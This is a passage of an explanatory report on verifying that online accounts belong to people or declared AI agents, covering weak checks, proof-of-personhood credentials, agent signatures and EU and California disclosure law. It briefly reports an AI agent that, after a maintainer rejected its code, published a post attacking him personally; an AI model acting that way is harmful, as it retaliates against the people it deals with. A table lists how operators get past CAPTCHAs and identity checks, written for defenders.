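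Published error rates can also be misleading. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter was removed incorrectly. Meta divides its mistakes by everything people posted, which is hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. The figure also covers posts, not accounts, and doesn't show what share of removals were wrong. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, has agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts.

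### What the common checks prove

Most challenges prove less than you would expect from their names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) surveyed the common ones in *Personhood credentials* and found that capable AI can defeat many of them, while others shut out real people or reveal too much about them. The table combines their findings with DiResta's and adds some people the challenges are likely to shut out.

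| Check | What passing it proves | Who may be unable to pass | How an operator gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved a puzzle | People with impaired sight or hearing | AI models or paid solvers |
| Code sent to a phone | The user can read messages sent to that number | People without a number of their own | Virtual or rented numbers |
| Paid subscription | The user has a means of payment | Poorer people and those without a card | Paying, or using virtual cards |
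| Identity document and selfie | The user has convincing images of a document and a matching face | People without papers, or who need to stay anonymous | AI-made images, or photographs bought from real people |
| Passkey or Face ID | Someone unlocked a device | People without a suitable device | One person unlocking devices for many accounts |
| Vouching by other users | Existing members accept the user | Newcomers and isolated people | Winning or buying members' trust |
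| Iris scan | A person whom the system had not registered came to a scanner | People who live far away, can't be scanned or refuse | Renting or buying the resulting credential |

CAPTCHAs are now the weakest of these checks. They first used distorted letters that software couldn't read, then a checkbox that measured mouse movements, and later scores that users never saw. Adler and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI systems could solve the puzzles. A CAPTCHA can still stop a crude script, but passing one is no evidence that a person is present.

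A phone check mainly adds cost, from a few cents to several dollars per account. Adler and colleagues argue that phone numbers aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. Phone checks still help a platform limit mass registration, but they do little against an operator who needs only a handful of accounts.

Identity documents are meant to provide stronger proof, but remote checks have become easier to fool. AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence, and sellers offer photographs of real people with their passports. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. A genuine document also reveals who someone is, although the platform only needs to know whether they are a distinct person.

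After the undisclosed experiment with AI-written arguments, Reddit planned to use outside services that would confirm a user was human without telling Reddit the user's name, Social Media Today reported. Under the scheme Reddit announced in March 2026, signs of automation, such as how quickly an account writes its posts, can trigger a check. Engadget reports that the first methods are passkeys and Face ID, and that Reddit may restrict an account that fails. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, the company was also considering outside biometric services and government documents. Reddit would rather not use the documents, but age-verification laws may require them in places such as Britain and Australia.

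Checking only suspicious accounts is a sensible use of a weak detector because it spares most people the trouble. But one employee with many phones could pass the check for many accounts and then hand each one back to an agent.

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a way to show that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without revealing who. Adler and colleagues propose a personhood credential. An issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can use it to connect a person's accounts on different services, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

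To get a credential, a person proves to the issuer that they are real and have not enrolled before, for instance by appearing in person or using an existing tax number. The credential stays on their phone. When a website requests it, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the credential is valid without revealing it. The website receives a pseudonym that is the same on every visit but different from the one any other website receives. The website's operator can therefore refuse a second account, or keep out someone they have banned, without learning the person's name.

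Adler and colleagues argue that AI can't forge such a credential, because AI can't appear in person or break the cryptography. But the limit of one per person applies to each issuer separately, so a website that accepts credentials from five issuers might have to accept five accounts from the same person. The credential also proves only that a person enrolled. Adler and colleagues admit that a service would struggle to notice if the holder later let an agent run the account.

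The largest existing system is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face and turns the images into an iris code. According to the company's description, quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the code shows whether the person has verified at an Orb before. The Orb then sends the encrypted images to the person's phone and deletes its own copy.

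About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, up from 6 million in July 2024, according to the company's figures. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that only about 1.1 million of them were in North America. Tinder is expanding an apparently optional test of World ID from Japan to the United States, letting users show that a real person is behind a profile. A network that required World ID from everyone would currently exclude nearly all of its American users.

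### Verified people for hire

The best evidence on what happens after verification comes from Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 that tried to give each person one account, one vote and one reward. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) examines its first three years. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, so that hardly anyone could verify more than one account. The puzzles kept bots from creating accounts.

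Operators then recruited real people to solve the puzzles, at best paying them for it, and kept the secret keys and control of the accounts themselves. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all Idena accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. One author founded Idena and another owns its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

Idena expected people to sell their accounts, so it locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw this money after the sale, which would destroy the account. That made buying an account risky, but it did not prevent renting, in which the same person kept coming back to solve the puzzles. Adler and colleagues also suggest regular re-authentication to guard against theft and transfer. Idena's experience suggests that this helps against sold credentials but not rented ones.

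Idena paid people to verify, which attracted operators whom a credential without payments might not attract. The payments were small, between $2 and $14 for about 30 minutes of work. At those rates, a thousand verified people would cost $2,000 to $14,000 every one to three weeks, whereas American phone checks for a thousand accounts cost about $260 once. Many spammers could not afford the recurring cost, but a government could.

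There are similar reports about the biometric systems. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* described allegations that fraudsters had bought iris scans to register with World, then called Worldcoin. The Conversation reported claims that speculators had persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and sell their World IDs. The company has since changed its system, but a better scanner can't stop users from selling access.

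An issuer can also fail to check people properly. DiResta reports that in leaked audio from 2025, the founder of Humanity Protocol, another provider, said it had verified only about one million of the roughly nine million people it had issued IDs to. A platform that accepts a credential should therefore audit the issuer and still watch for verified accounts that act together.

Proof of personhood helps defenders even when an operator rents someone else's credential, because if the platform bans the account, the operator has to find another person, not just another phone number. It is therefore more useful for limiting large networks than for deciding whether a particular stranger is honest.

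### The privacy objection

People can't replace their iris patterns after a leak as they would a password. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could gain a way to track people across borders. DiResta adds that identity systems tend to grow beyond their original purpose. The US Social Security card once carried a notice that it was not for identification, yet tax offices and banks came to rely on the number. A credential that starts as an option on a dating app could become a requirement for taking part in public life, and a hostile government could deny it to dissidents.

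Adler and colleagues reply that a well-designed credential reveals less than the alternatives. A website that can't distinguish people from agents may start to demand passports, which connect everything a person writes there to their legal name. A personhood credential would let the same person stay anonymous, and it doesn't have to rely on biometrics. The cryptography is still developing. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* as the start of an effort to give such systems a rigorous foundation.

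The reply addresses the fear that the credential itself will connect someone's accounts, provided the issuer builds it as promised. It doesn't address exclusion or the concern that governments and companies will demand the credential more and more often. Adler and colleagues also acknowledge that websites could keep tracking people by other methods. Most Americans seem unconvinced about using such credentials for social media. In a survey DiResta conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more than 75% of respondents said they would use them for financial or medical services, but only about 25% would for social media.

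A reasonable compromise is to ask for proof of personhood only where many accounts could do serious damage, or when other evidence makes an account suspicious. The platform should accept credentials from several issuers and offer an alternative to people who can't or won't use any of them. This weakens the protection, since one person could obtain several credentials, but it keeps any single company or government from deciding who counts as a person.

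### Agents that sign their requests

Declared agents need a different kind of proof, because they don't claim to be people. An agent's owner can keep a secret key and publish a matching public one. The agent uses the secret key to add a digital signature to each request, and the website uses the public key to check that the request came from that agent and that nobody altered it on the way. If the agent misbehaves, the website can block its key.

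A signature alone doesn't show that a real person is behind the agent. Adler and colleagues suggest connecting agents to their owner's personhood credential. The website could then detect that ten agents belong to one person, without learning who that person is, and suspend that person's right to send agents. signumgc's *Prevent Double Human* describes a product of this kind, World's AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World ID to agents. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to confirm that a human approved certain actions by an AI system.

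DiResta describes a case where this would have helped. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a post attacking him personally. Its owner was hard to trace, and Shambaugh wrote that it is impossible to find out whose computer such an agent runs on. If the project had accepted only signed agents with a credential behind them, it could have suspended the owner without knowing his name, though suing him would still have required it.

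For detecting fakes, the main benefit of agent signatures is that a platform can set lawful agents aside before it runs a detector, which leaves fewer innocent accounts to flag. Adler and colleagues also expect that once trustworthy agents identify themselves, people will become suspicious of those that don't. That may work among accounts that admit to being agents, but a missing signature doesn't expose a socialbot, because it claims to be a person and people don't have agent signatures either. Owners will sign their agents only if signing brings them few disadvantages. In the *FP-Agent* study, the free version of Cloudflare's protection fully blocked only the agent that openly identified itself, which gives owners a reason not to sign.

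### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Daws (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, reports that it covers providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

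The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to John's *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August* (2026). The Act's separate penalties for high-risk systems are on hold, but Fadilpašić's *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* (2026) points out that the delay doesn't extend to Article 50. News reports disagree about when the duty to mark AI-generated output started. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives 2 December, perhaps because some systems had extra time. Both dates have now passed.

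The Act doesn't count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer, so a person who polishes her personal posts with AI has no duty to label them. A platform therefore shouldn't assume that an unlabelled post with traces of AI is illegal, let alone that a fake account wrote it.

Disclosure rules would often prohibit a socialbot from hiding that it is a bot, but its operator already intends to deceive people and may be in another country, beyond the reach of enforcement. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove the software that marks its output. The rules are more likely to change what established companies do, since a company that sells undisclosed personas in Europe will risk a large fine. If these companies' agents disclose that they are AI, platforms will have fewer lawful agents to mistake for fakes.

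California's 2018 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. DiResta notes that the duty to disclose falls on whoever runs the bot, not on the platform, and she found no reported case of enforcement. The law as passed may not cover a socialbot that befriends an employee to learn about her company, because the bot is neither selling anything nor seeking a vote.
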